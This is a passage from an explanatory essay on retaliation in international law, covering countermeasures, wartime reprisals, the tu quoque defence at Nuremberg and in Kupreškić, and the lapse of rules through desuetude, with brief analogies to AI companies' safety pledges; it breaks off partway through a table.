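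Countermeasures are meant to make the other state comply with its obligations, so a state should, as far as possible, choose ones it can undo. Some can't be undone. If a state withholds notice of an activity, for instance, giving notice afterwards is worthless. Permanent damage begins to look like punishment, which the Commission ruled out. Once the other state has stopped and made amends, the countermeasures must end at once. They must also stop if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the wrongdoer is obstructing the court.

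Some duties stay in force whatever the other side has done. The injured state may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights, take reprisals that humanitarian law forbids, or break a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. It must also keep following any procedure for settling the dispute, and it must leave the other side's diplomats and embassies alone. The Commission included the last exception because governments need their diplomats most during a quarrel, and if a host state could retaliate against them they would become "resident hostages".

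The Commission left open whether a state that the breach did not injure may take countermeasures. In 1978, for instance, the United States banned trade with Uganda over atrocities that Idi Amin's government had committed against Ugandans. The Commission called the practice embryonic, and Article 54 provides only that the other Articles don't prejudice the right to take "lawful measures" in such a case, without defining which measures are lawful.

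### Four retaliations that went to judgment

In October 1914, before Germany and Portugal were at war, a German party crossed from South West Africa into Portuguese Angola. According to Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*, poor translation and a series of misunderstandings led Portuguese troops to kill three of the Germans. The dead were a civil servant and two officers, and German colonial troops then attacked six Portuguese border forts, according to *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013). The Portuguese commander abandoned a large area, local people rose up behind his retreating army, and in 1915 Portugal had to send an expedition to retake the territory.

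Germany called its attacks reprisals, but in 1928 the arbitrators rejected that defence for three reasons. The killings were a mistake and had not violated international law, Germany had not demanded satisfaction first, and the attacks were out of all proportion to the deaths of three men. Lawyers still cite the award for these conditions, although the arbitrators were prepared to condemn only grossly excessive reprisals, a looser standard of proportionality than the one the Commission later wrote.

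In a dispute between France and the United States over the size of an aeroplane, the conditions worked as intended. A 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes let American airlines fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan Am told the French authorities that from 1 May it would fly the route six times a week, with passengers changing in London from a Boeing 747 to the smaller 727. France refused, arguing that because the agreement covered changes of aircraft in France and the United States, it gave no right to make one in a third country. The American embassy asked France to reconsider.

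Pan Am flew anyway. On the first two days the French police only wrote reports, but on 3 May they surrounded the aircraft at Orly and made the captain fly it back to London without letting anyone off. The United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the official report of the arbitration, sets out what happened next. On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, with Pan Am to keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May its aviation regulator ordered French airlines to file their schedules. On 13 May France agreed to arbitration in principle but objected to the order. On 31 May the regulator barred Air France from flying its three weekly services between Paris and Los Angeles, starting on 12 July and lasting as long as France kept Pan Am out.

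It never did, because on 11 July the two governments agreed to arbitrate and the regulator withdrew its orders. They also agreed that Pan Am could make 95 flights each way with the change of aircraft before 10 December, about three quarters of the number it had planned. On 9 December the arbitrators held, by two votes to one, that Pan Am had the right to change aircraft in London as long as the service was continuous. They held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did.

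The arbitrators found proportionality the hardest question. Banning Air France's Los Angeles flights was not obviously equivalent to stopping Pan Am's Paris service, and the Commission later thought the American measure rather harsher in economic terms. The tribunal considered more than the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar aviation agreements with many other countries and France's position threatened a principle that mattered far beyond one route. On that basis the ban did not appear clearly disproportionate, though the arbitrators admitted that their assessment was very approximate. Paul Reuter, whom France had appointed, agreed with the reasoning and the answer but wrote that one might still have serious doubts about proportionality.

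France had argued that the United States should have negotiated before acting. The tribunal replied that a state may take countermeasures during negotiations, and even after the parties have agreed to arbitrate, until the arbitrators can order interim measures. In the meantime the state must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration, as the United States had. The tribunal also recognized that such disputes can easily escalate, and said that a state taking countermeasures should bet on its opponent's wisdom, not its weakness. In 1979 a US Senate committee concluded from the affair that an effective power to retaliate deterred foreign governments from restricting American airlines.

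In the next case, the retaliating state lost even though it had a good complaint. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary, under pressure from environmental protests, stopped its work and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia, which had already spent heavily, dammed the river on its own territory in October 1992 and diverted most of the water into its canal.

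The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, decided the case in 1997. Hungary had broken the treaty and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work, so the first conditions for a countermeasure were met. But the Court held the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the wetlands downstream. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether a countermeasure must be reversible.

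Hungary's argument from treaty law also failed. In May 1992 it announced that it was terminating the 1977 treaty, partly because of the Czechoslovak plan. The Court held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build on its own territory and broke the treaty only when it diverted the water five months later, so Hungary had invoked a breach that hadn't happened yet. Both sides had now violated the treaty, but the Court held that it was still in force because mutual violations of this kind could not by themselves release either party.

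Greece tried all the available arguments at once in a dispute with its northern neighbour, which called itself the Republic of Macedonia and which the UN provisionally called the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia. Greece has a region that is also called Macedonia. In a 1995 Interim Accord, Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations under the provisional name, but at a summit in Bucharest in April 2008 it objected to the neighbour's joining NATO.

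In the ICJ's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), Greece made three fallback arguments in case the Court found, as it did, that Greece had broken its promise. One was the old *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, under which a party need not perform if the other side has not performed. Greece said that this argument, unlike the others, required neither notice nor proof beforehand. It also argued that it was responding to a material breach under Article 60, and that its objection was a lawful countermeasure. Its lawyers had at first told the Court that they were not relying on countermeasures.

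All three pleas depended on breaches by the other side, so the Court examined each of the six that Greece alleged. These included claims that Skopje had negotiated in bad faith, allowed hostile propaganda in school textbooks, and renamed its airport after a figure from Greek history. The Court required clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, and it noted that Greece itself had rejected a name the UN mediator proposed weeks before the summit. The only breach it found was in 2004, when an army regiment used an ancient symbol that the Accord prohibited. Greece complained, and the use stopped that year.

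That single breach couldn't support any of the pleas. It was too minor to be material, whatever a literal reading of Article 60 might allow. A countermeasure in 2008 could not have aimed to stop something that had ended in 2004. Greece had not shown that the symbol was why it objected to NATO membership, so its first plea failed even on the conditions Greece itself had proposed. The Court therefore left open whether the maxim is part of international law. Simma (2011), in *Application of Interim Accord*, agreed that all the defences failed but would have settled that question too. In his view, Article 60 now governs the matter and excludes a looser plea that needs no notice.

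Skopje won only a declaration that Greece had acted unlawfully. The country did not join NATO until 2020, after agreeing with Greece to change its name to North Macedonia.

### Reprisals in war

States have largely given up reprisals in peacetime, at least in law, because countermeasures may not involve force. In war, the parties are already using force, and a reprisal may be, for example, the use of a forbidden weapon against an enemy that has broken the laws of war. Many states followed this logic when they accepted the 1925 ban on poison gas, reserving the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first.

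Rule 145 in Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, which comes from a large study of state practice by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets strict conditions on wartime reprisals that the law does not ban outright. The conditions resemble those for countermeasures. The enemy must have committed a serious violation, and the state must investigate carefully before concluding that it has. The state must also have tried other means, given a warning, and kept its response proportionate. The government must make the decision, rather than a commander in the field. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* also lists the duty to stop as soon as the enemy complies.

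Rules 146 and 147 forbid reprisals against people protected by the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and against objects protected by those conventions or the 1954 convention on cultural property. The protected people include prisoners of war, the wounded, medical staff and civilians under enemy occupation. But the 1949 conventions did not protect civilians in a country's own towns from being bombed in reprisal for that country's bombing of enemy towns.

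Additional Protocol I of 1977 closed the gap for the states that joined it, which do not include the United States. According to the ICRC, it always prohibits reprisals against civilians, civilian property, things that civilians need to survive, the natural environment, and works such as dams and nuclear power stations whose destruction could release dangerous forces. The ICRC's study did not conclude that a complete ban on reprisals against enemy civilians had become customary law, because a handful of states still claimed the right to carry them out. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal went further in its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000.

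The United Kingdom is one of that handful. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, it would consider itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol otherwise prohibits. It would act only if the enemy ignored a formal warning, and only after a decision at the highest level of government. The measures would have to be proportionate, stay within the 1949 conventions, serve only to make the enemy stop, and end when the violations did. Britain therefore makes part of its duty to protect civilians depend on the enemy's conduct, although the Protocol treats that duty as absolute.

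The best argument for keeping some right of reprisal is that nothing else may stop violations during a war. *Legal Regulation of Belligerent Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law (2012)* points out that the law of war has hardly any bodies or procedures of its own for effective enforcement, and that armies historically relied on reprisals as a sanction. Trials are held after the war, if at all, and mostly for the losing side. An enemy that bombs cities has less reason to stop if it expects no reply in kind. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because when it works, there is no violation to record.

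The moral objection to reprisals against civilians is that they deliberately harm people for what somebody else did, and the victims seldom have any influence over the decision that provoked the reprisal. The practical objection is that the enemy rarely accepts that it started. During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq shelled and bombed each other's cities for years, and each described its attacks as reprisals for the other's.

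Even a mild reprisal can go wrong. After the raid on Dieppe in 1942, the Germans found a British order to tie prisoners' hands and responded by shackling well over a thousand captured Allied soldiers. Britain had the same number of German prisoners shackled, and Germany then tripled the number it had shackled. The British stopped after about two months, but the Germans kept some prisoners in shackles for almost another year. Both governments had already accepted a 1929 convention that forbade reprisals against prisoners. The matching response made things worse for the prisoners it was supposed to help, and the exchange began to wind down when one side stopped matching, which is some evidence against the argument from deterrence.

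### Each state as its own judge

The conditions for lawful retaliation are quite sensible, and most would suit a careful player of tit-for-tat. Their weakness is that there is usually no court both sides must accept, so the state that believes itself the victim decides whether there was a breach, how serious it was, and what reply would be fair. The Air Services tribunal acknowledged this when it said that each state establishes its own legal position towards others.

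| Retaliating state | Had the other side broken a rule? | Was the retaliation lawful? | Time until the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | No | No | More than 13 years |
| United States, 1978 | Yes | Yes | About 6 months |
| Czechoslovakia, 1992 | Yes | No, disproportionate | Nearly 5 years |
| Greece, 2008 | Once, briefly, four years earlier | No | More than 3 years |

Four cases can't show how often states get retaliation wrong, because a government that retaliates in a plainly lawful way seldom ends up before a judge. They do suggest that governments are poor at judging whether their own retaliation is proportionate, and that correction tends to come late. By the time the Court ruled on the Danube dispute, Czechoslovakia no longer existed and the diverted river had been running through Slovakia's canal for years.

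Mistaken retaliation is itself a breach, and the other state may lawfully take countermeasures against it. If that state also misjudges, both can keep breaking their obligations while sincerely believing that they are enforcing the law. This is Molander's problem of noise, except that states make mistakes about the law as well as the facts. Stronger states are also better placed to retaliate. The United States could threaten Air France's service to Los Angeles, but a country with no foreign airline worth excluding could only have protested through its diplomats.

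States have sometimes agreed to let a third party decide whether and how much they may retaliate. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not retaliate against illegal trade measures until the organisation authorises it, and if they dispute the amount, an arbitrator sets a ceiling. Third World Network reported that when the European Union won its case over American subsidies to Boeing, the arbitrator allowed countermeasures worth up to about $3.99 billion a year. The United States already had permission to retaliate for up to about $7.5 billion a year over subsidies to Airbus. Each side imposed tariffs within its limit, and in 2021 they agreed to suspend them for five years.

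Even this arrangement depends on the cooperation of the states that made it. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to file an appeal that the body cannot hear, which leaves the winner without authority to retaliate.

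## Why "you did it too" rarely works as a defence

A state that takes countermeasures accepts that it must give notice, keep its response in proportion and stop when the other side does. A party that answers an accusation with "you did it too" accepts none of these conditions and carries on. Courts have almost always rejected this argument, known as *tu quoque*, when a defendant offered it as an excuse, but some other arguments made in the same words have succeeded more often.

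Suppose the baker's rival complains that she opened on a Sunday, and she replies that he has done it too. She may mean that his conduct excuses hers, so she did nothing wrong. She may instead be offering his conduct as evidence of what they agreed. If he has delivered bread to the hospital every Sunday since they made the agreement, and now complains that she does the same, then probably neither of them meant it to cover hospital orders. Or she may be objecting to selective enforcement. If the traders' association fines her for opening and never fines him, because he chairs it, she can call the fine unfair without denying that she opened.

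### Dönitz and the submarines

Admiral Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines at the start of the Second World War and its whole navy from 1943. At Nuremberg, Allied prosecutors accused him of unrestricted submarine warfare, which means sinking merchant ships without warning. The London Protocol of 1936, which Germany had accepted, required a submarine to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, unless it refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather with land or another ship nearby. To obey, a submarine had to surface, where even a merchant ship's gun could sink it.

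The prosecutors also accused Dönitz of wanting his crews to kill survivors. Their main evidence, according to *How a US War Crime Against a German Rescue Mission Helped Exonerate* (2025), was the Laconia Order. In September 1942 a German submarine captain sank the British liner *Laconia*, found that she was carrying Italian prisoners of war, and began rescuing everyone he could. An American aircraft bombed his submarine during the rescue, and Dönitz then issued the order, which forbade his captains to rescue the crews of ships they sank.

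Dönitz's lawyer, a German naval judge named Otto Kranzbühler, asked to put written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. The British prosecutor objected that American conduct was irrelevant. Kranzbühler replied that he was not trying to show that the Americans had broken the law. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes him as saying that the US Navy had "acted strictly in accordance with International Law". He argued that two navies that fought in the same way must have understood the Protocol in the same way, and that it did not protect merchant ships that took part in the war by carrying guns or radioing submarines' positions.

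Nimitz answered that the United States had ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American submarines customarily attacked merchant ships without warning, except for hospital ships and others promised safe passage. They generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so put the submarine at undue extra risk or kept it from its mission. He justified the order by citing the Japanese attacks of 7 December, which makes it sound like a reprisal.

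In his closing speech in July 1946, Kranzbühler also argued that breaching the submarine rules was not a crime. According to the trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, he said that a 1922 resolution had proposed criminal prosecution for such breaches, but the naval powers left the proposal out of their 1930 London treaty, apparently because they thought criminal law could not solve the problems of naval warfare.

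The judges refused to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, told them to report submarines by radio and announced in October 1939 that they should ram submarines if possible. But the judges held that he had broken the Protocol by ordering his captains to sink neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared closed. He had also broken it by forbidding rescue, since the Protocol required a captain who could not rescue a crew to let the ship pass. They did not find it proved that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, though they thought his orders were ambiguous and deserved the strongest censure.

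The Nuremberg judges declined to punish Dönitz for the breaches of submarine warfare law they had found, mainly because of Admiral Nimitz's answers about American submarine warfare and a British Admiralty order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Dönitz received ten years for other crimes, including waging aggressive war. The judges made the same finding on submarine warfare about his predecessor, Admiral Erich Raeder.

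The tribunal found that Dönitz had breached the Protocol and used Allied conduct only to decide his punishment, so Citizendium oversimplifies when it describes his case as the only one in which the tribunal accepted a *tu quoque* defence. If Allied conduct had excused him, or had shown that the Protocol permitted what he did, the judges would have found no breaches. The judgment therefore supports the objection to selective enforcement, but only at sentencing. Kranzbühler's argument about the meaning of the rule succeeded for the armed British ships, but mainly because of how Britain had used them.

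Scholars disagree about whether the law required even this concession. The usual starting point is Sienho Yee's 2004 article, *The Tu Quoque Argument as a Defence to International Crimes, Prosecution or Punishment*. According to Lieblich's *Whataboutism in International Law* (2024), Yee thinks the tribunal accepted the argument as a bar to punishing Dönitz, though not as a denial of guilt. Borrelli's *Between Show-Trials and Utopia* (2019) instead argues that the judges held back because their position was uncomfortable, not because of any legal principle. The memoirs of Francis Biddle, the American judge, give Borrelli's reading some support, since they record a fear that punishing Dönitz for this would make the court "look like fools". The text of the judgment fits either view, because the judges never explained why Allied conduct should affect the sentence.

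Arguing about what a rule means can still help a defendant when the rule is vague. PBS reported that the American law professor Michael Scharf suggested Saddam Hussein might do this if charged with aggression for invading Kuwait. His lawyers could say that the world's divided response to the American invasion of Iraq showed that the crime had no clear definition. Iraq executed him in 2006 for killings unrelated to the invasion of Kuwait, so no court had to rule on the argument.

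### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

After the main Nuremberg trial, American judges held twelve more there, and defendants in several of them cited Allied crimes as a defence. Heller's *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (2011) finds that this failed every time. Officials on trial for aggressive war argued that the Soviet Union had no right to make the law that applied to them, because it had secretly agreed to Germany's invasion of Poland and planned its own. The judges answered that a law remains valid even if one of the legislators who voted for it breaks it. Leaders of the *Einsatzgruppen*, the SS killing squads, argued without success that Allied bombing had killed civilians too.

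The fullest explanation of why the excuse fails came half a century later, from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the *Kupreškić* case. On 16 April 1993 Bosnian Croat soldiers attacked the village of Ahmići in central Bosnia and killed more than a hundred of its Muslim inhabitants. The ICRC's *Charges*, which reprints extracts from the judgment, includes the prosecutors' account of one house, where attackers shot a couple and their two children, one aged four and the other three months, and set the furniture on fire. In January 2000 the trial judges convicted five of the six accused and sentenced them to between 6 and 25 years in prison, according to the tribunal's summary on the ICTY website. An appeal court freed three of the five in 2001 because the evidence against them was too weak, but it did not change the ruling on *tu quoque*.

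The defence had suggested that Muslims were carrying out similar attacks on Croats in the same valley. The judges refused to consider this as a justification. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, they reasoned that if they accepted it, the enemy's breaches would "justify similar breaches by a belligerent". That would make humanitarian law a bargain that each army keeps only while the other does.

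The judges gave several reasons why humanitarian law is not a reciprocal exchange. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states promise to respect the rules "in all circumstances", and no state may absolve itself or another of liability for grave breaches. The judges conceded that this second provision concerns the liability of states, but thought it would be odd if individuals could escape more easily. They added that a state owes these duties to the international community as a whole, so every other state has a legal interest in them and one enemy's crimes cannot cancel them. They also cited Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention, which bars a state from suspending humanitarian protections even after a material breach. The judges called such duties absolute, while Fitzmaurice had called them "integral".

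That conclusion has attracted little opposition, but the judges also said that customary law forbids reprisals against civilians in combat zones, even by states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary rules normally need consistent practice as well as *opinio juris*, and the judges admitted that no such practice had recently emerged. They argued that *opinio juris* could count for more here because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that invokes humanity and public conscience where the treaties are silent. Their evidence included a 1970 General Assembly resolution, the large number of states that had joined the Protocol, and how seldom warring states had claimed a right to such reprisals.

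This evidence is weak. A state that joins a treaty does not show that it thinks the treaty's rules bind everyone else, and governments may stay silent for many reasons. Britain's 2004 military manual called the reasoning unconvincing and rejected the result. The judges did not need the argument for their verdict, since Croatia and Bosnia had both joined the Protocol. They also wrote that reprisals had lost their old justification because war crimes trials were beginning to enforce the law fairly well. But their own tribunal, which the UN set up in 1993, had not prevented the massacre at Srebrenica two years later. The rejection of *tu quoque* survives these criticisms, because even a lawyer who accepts such reprisals requires a warning and a decision at the top of government, and a defendant who only points to the enemy's crimes shows neither.

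### The court that ignores its own side's crimes

The best argument for *tu quoque* is that a court's right to punish people depends on its law applying to everyone. If the governments that run the court exempt themselves, it punishes people for losing a war as much as for their crimes, and its verdicts lose authority even if they are all correct.

Heller's most troubling example is the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Heller considers the convictions just, but argues that the prosecutors and judges did everything they could to obscure American wartime experiments that differed from the German ones only in degree. Many Japanese doctors whose experiments were as brutal received immunity in exchange for their results. At the Tokyo trial of Japan's leaders, the Indian judge Radhabinod Pal dissented partly on similar grounds. Pal held that aggressive war had not been a crime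 when Japan waged it, and cited the West's own conquests in Asia as evidence. Formally this was an argument about the rule, but Lieblich observes that it was clearly also a criticism of the judging powers.

The loss of authority can have practical effects, because international courts depend on governments to make arrests. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, who was due to attend a summit in South Africa. A South African official complained that the court had never indicted Tony Blair or George W. Bush over Iraq, and the government was reportedly planning to change its law so that it could avoid arresting Putin. He attended by video instead. The argument can also sway public opinion after it has failed in court. Borrelli describes how the lawyer Jacques Vergès defended the Algerian nationalist Djamila Bouhired before a French military court in 1957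 by attacking French colonial rule. Vergès knew this was no legal defence, but the publicity helped win her a presidential pardon.

Letting a guilty defendant go does nothing for the other side's victims and denies justice to the defendant's own victims. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Against Tu Quoque*, adds that punishing only the losers of a war deters crimes better than punishing nobody, since commanders don't know in advance who will win. Selective prosecution is also hard to avoid. Afronomicslaw's *Victors’ Justice, Double Standards, and the Civil Society Tribunals* points out that governments help most readily to arrest their enemies, so a rule that courts must prosecute all sides or nobody would usually mean prosecuting nobody.

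This seems right for massacres. It is less convincing when the enforcing side routinely did the same thing, as the American navy did in the Pacific, because commanders then learn little from a conviction except to avoid losing. The Nuremberg judges' comparison with a legislature has the same weakness. Legislators can be tried under the laws they pass, but the Allies did not try their own leaders in these courts.

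Lieblich takes a middle position, arguing that an accuser has a duty to be consistent when it exercises public power, for instance by prosecuting individuals, acting through a UN body or claiming to enforce rules on behalf of the whole world. The duty is stronger when a strong state accuses a weak one. An accuser that faces a fair charge of hypocrisy must explain why the cases differ or how it will correct the unfairness. If it can do neither, one has to weigh the gravity of the inconsistency against that of the crime, though the inconsistency never makes the crime lawful. In *Hamster in a Wheel* (Opinio Juris, 2022), the legal scholar Ralph Wilde similarly argues that Western double standards do not justify Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but that Russia is not the only one complaining about them.

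### Whose duty, and to whom

Between equals, a general charge of hypocrisy carries even less weight. In Lieblich's example, Jamal sues Nur for breach of contract, and Nur answers that Jamal broke a similar contract with Shada. That may embarrass Jamal, but it is no defence, since what he owed Shada does not concern Nur. It would be different if Jamal had broken his contract with Nur.

In 1937 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, rejected a Dutch complaint about a Belgian lock that was similar to one the Netherlands had already built. An 1863 treaty controlled how much water each country took from the River Meuse for its canals, and the Dutch objected that the Belgian lock let in water from another source. The Court relied largely on its reading of the treaty, but added that the Dutch could hardly complain of a practice for which they had set the example.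 Judge Manley Hudson went further, saying that a party that keeps breaking a reciprocal duty should not get a remedy when the other party commits the same breach.

Courts have not made "you did it too" a general defence. *Strolling by the River Meuse* (Shrivastava and Lakra, 2022) argues that international law has no general principle barring a state with "unclean hands" from bringing a claim. Even where the argument has force, the complaining state may lose only a remedy. Hungary and Czechoslovakia both broke their treaty on the Danube, but it remained binding.

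But the two canal-builders owed their duties to each other, whereas the people of Ahmići had made no bargain with anyone. If the bakers had each promised the tenants upstairs not to run noisy ovens at night, one baker's breach would not excuse the other for waking them. The same applies when an AI company drops a safeguard because a rival did. The rival may have lost its right to complain, but most of the people who bear the added risk never broke a promise to the company.

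## How a rule dies from repeated breach: desuetude

A party that says "you did it too" still accepts that the rule exists. After enough breaches, someone will claim that it no longer does. If both bakers have opened every Sunday for ten years without complaint, most people would agree that their promise to close has lapsed, though neither announced it. If they have opened for three Sundays and quarrelled about it each time, the promise plainly hasn't lapsed. Desuetude is the doctrine for cases between these two, and lawyers agree about it much less than they do about countermeasures or *tu quoque*.

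The idea of desuetude is at least as old as Roman law. The jurist Julian reasoned that laws bind people only because the people have accepted them, so the people can repeal a law "through disuse by the silent consent of all" (quoted in a reader comment on *The Death of a Customary Rule of International Law*, Opinio Juris, 2009).

English law took the opposite view. In November 1817 Abraham Thornton, accused of murder by the dead woman's brother, claimed trial by battle, which nobody in England had fought for centuries. The judges held in 1818 that he had the right to it because Parliament had never repealed it. The brother declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament abolished trial by battle in 1819. International law has no parliament to repeal disused rules, so its lawyers need another way to tell when a rule has lapsed.

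### Treaties that nobody applies any more

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists the ways a treaty can end and treats the list as complete, and desuetude isn't on it. The International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, left it out deliberately. In 1963 the Commission had before it a report with a section on the "duration, termination and obsolescence of treaties", but by 1966 it had decided that obsolescence did not need its own rule. Its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that disuse may be the factual cause of a treaty's end, but that the legal basis is the parties' consent to abandon it, which one can infer from their conduct. That consent falls under what is now Article 54, which lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree.

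The difference matters to a party that has kept its word, because if disuse alone could end a treaty, violators could free themselves by violating it for long enough. In the Commission's view, they also need the other parties to acquiesce, because ending a treaty takes away every party's rights under it. One party that keeps objecting can, in principle, keep the treaty in force.

The Commission was willing to let practice change a treaty as well as end it. Its draft included an article on such changes and cited a 1963 arbitration between France and the United States. The arbitration found that the two governments' conduct had altered one point of their 1946 aviation agreement, the same agreement they disputed in 1978. Governments deleted the article at the Vienna conference, partly because they disliked the idea of officials amending treaties by habit. But they kept a related article, under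 which a state that learns of a material breach and carries on for years as if nothing had happened may lose the right to cite that breach as a ground for suspending the treaty.

Few people regret the provisions that have lapsed. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 requires a state that holds prisoners of war to give them a monthly advance of pay in Swiss francs, according to rank. The law professor Kenneth Anderson calls the requirement "now-quaint" and says nobody seems much worried about it (Anderson (2005), in *Michael Glennon's "How International Rules Die"*). The *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, finds candidates for desuetude in nearly every chapter of the law of war. It describes states gradually excusing themselves from a duty, first as a matter of policy, then by routine and custom, and finally as a matter of law.

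Other provisions have lapsed without being formally removed. Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter exempt certain measures against the Allies' enemies in the Second World War from the Charter's restrictions on force. The General Assembly recognised in 1995 that these clauses had become obsolete, but the Charter still contains them. In November 2025, during a quarrel over Taiwan, China's embassy in Tokyo cited them against Japan. The Japanese foreign ministry replied that China had voted for the 1995 resolution.

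### When a breach makes new law

Customary law has no text to amend, so it usually changes when a state does what the old rule forbids. In September 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and other resources of the US continental shelf, far beyond the narrow coastal waters that states then controlled. Existing law gave him little support. But other coastal states made similar claims instead of protesting, and a 1958 treaty recognised their right to these resources. If they had protested, Truman's claim would probably have counted as a breach.

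A customary rule can also lapse with nothing more specific to replace it. Custom consists of general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. Alexianu (2026), in *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition*, notes that lawyers have not settled whether a rule lapses when the practice ends, when the belief ends, or only when both do. The Opinio Juris post raises the awkward case of states that keep doing what the rule required, but only because it suits them. The rule's lapse would then go unnoticed until the conduct no longer suited one of them.

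In 1986, the International Court of Justice explained how to interpret a breach of a rule, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and supported the contras, rebels trying to overthrow its government. An American reservation kept the Court from applying the UN Charter directly, so it had to establish whether customary international law also prohibited force. This was difficult because states had used force fairly often since 1945.

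In paragraph 186 of the judgment, the Court answered that practice need not match a rule perfectly. It is enough that states generally follow the rule and generally treat departures from it as breaches. If a state breaks a recognised rule but defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, its defence serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception covers what it did.

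Under paragraph 207 of the Nicaragua judgment, custom may change when a state claims a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states share the claim in principle, as happened after Truman's claim to the continental shelf. American officials had sometimes justified interventions by pointing to a country's ideology or the size of its arsenal, but the Court treated these as statements of policy, not of law. In legal argument, the United States had relied only on collective self-defence. Because it had not even proposed a right to help rebels overthrow a government, the existing rule against intervention did not change.

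Glennon (2003), in *Sometimes a Great Notion*, calls the test in paragraph 186 circular. He argues that a state may object to a rule altogether and plead an exception only to avoid retribution. He thinks it makes more sense to conclude that a state that breaks a rule disagrees with it. He is right that a plea is weak evidence of what a government privately wants. But a government that fears retribution must think that others are still ready to enforce the rule, which is fairly good evidence that the rule is in force. A plea of self-defence also commits the state to showing that somebody attacked it, and other governments can check whether that happened.

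### Franck, Henkin and Glennon on the ban on force

Most legal debate about desuetude concerns Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack and when the Security Council authorises it. A state may also invite foreign troops in.

In 1970, 25 years after the UN Charter was signed, Franck concluded in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* that its ban on the use of force had failed. One reason he gave was that many wars were now civil wars with foreign help, in which outsiders could seldom establish who had attacked whom. When Lebanon complained in 1958 that armed men were coming in from Syria, UN observers could not confirm large-scale infiltration, and the United States sent in its marines anyway.

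Franck also blamed the superpowers for claiming special rights in their own regions. After sending troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, President Johnson said his goal was to help prevent another communist state in the hemisphere. Three years later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and told the Security Council that events there concerned only the Czechoslovak people and the other socialist states. Each superpower had given the other a precedent. Franck thought the deeper problem was that the ban on force didn't fit what powerful states took to be their interests, and that they usually followed those interests instead.

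Louis Henkin of Columbia University replied in 1971 that it was too soon to declare the Article dead, though he granted that its condition was grave. He objected that Franck judged it only by its failures, since wars that governments decide not to fight leave no record. Henkin thought the ban had become a real standard of conduct and had deterred breaches, and he feared that declaring it dead would end the deterrence it still provided.

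Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, turned Franck's diagnosis into a general theory in his 2005 article *How International Rules Die*. He argues that when states violate a treaty or customary rule often enough, it is replaced by one that leaves them free to do as they like. He reasons that international rules rest on consent, and that states can withdraw consent by their conduct as well as give it. How often states violate a rule shows whether it still binds. Much also depends on whether the conditions for cooperation exist, including social norms that support the legal rule, so two rules with the same number of breaches may fare differently.

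Glennon recognized that a scholar who announces that a good rule has lapsed may help make it so by encouraging states to ignore it. He conceded that pretending the rule still holds sometimes works for a while, but he thought it unwise because it hides the need for reform and makes lawyers less believable when a rule does hold.

Franck was not persuaded, although he had declared the ban on force dead in 1970 and, more or less, again after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In an exchange of letters with Glennon in the *American Journal of International Law*, he wrote that legitimate institutions should declare a law's desuetude, not a state that wants to escape the law. He pointed out that Glennon's 1990 article on the ivory trade had criticised poachers and rogue governments and proposed reforms to the treaty, without concluding that everybody was free to hunt elephants. Glennon protested that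 pointing out the damage from violations is not the same as recommending them. Franck's rule would stop a violator from judging its own case, but it leaves most rules without anybody who can declare them lapsed, since no international body has that job and the Court hears only the disputes that states bring to it.

### Four signs, and the raid on Caracas

These arguments give four signs that a rule has lapsed and not merely been broken. The signs would apply to any shared rule that has no regular court to enforce it, including AI companies' pledges.

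| Sign | The rule is broken but in force | The rule is lapsing |
|---|---|---|
| What violators say | They hide the breach, deny it or plead an exception | They openly reject the rule or ignore it |
| How others react | Many protest and call it a breach | Most keep silent or approve |
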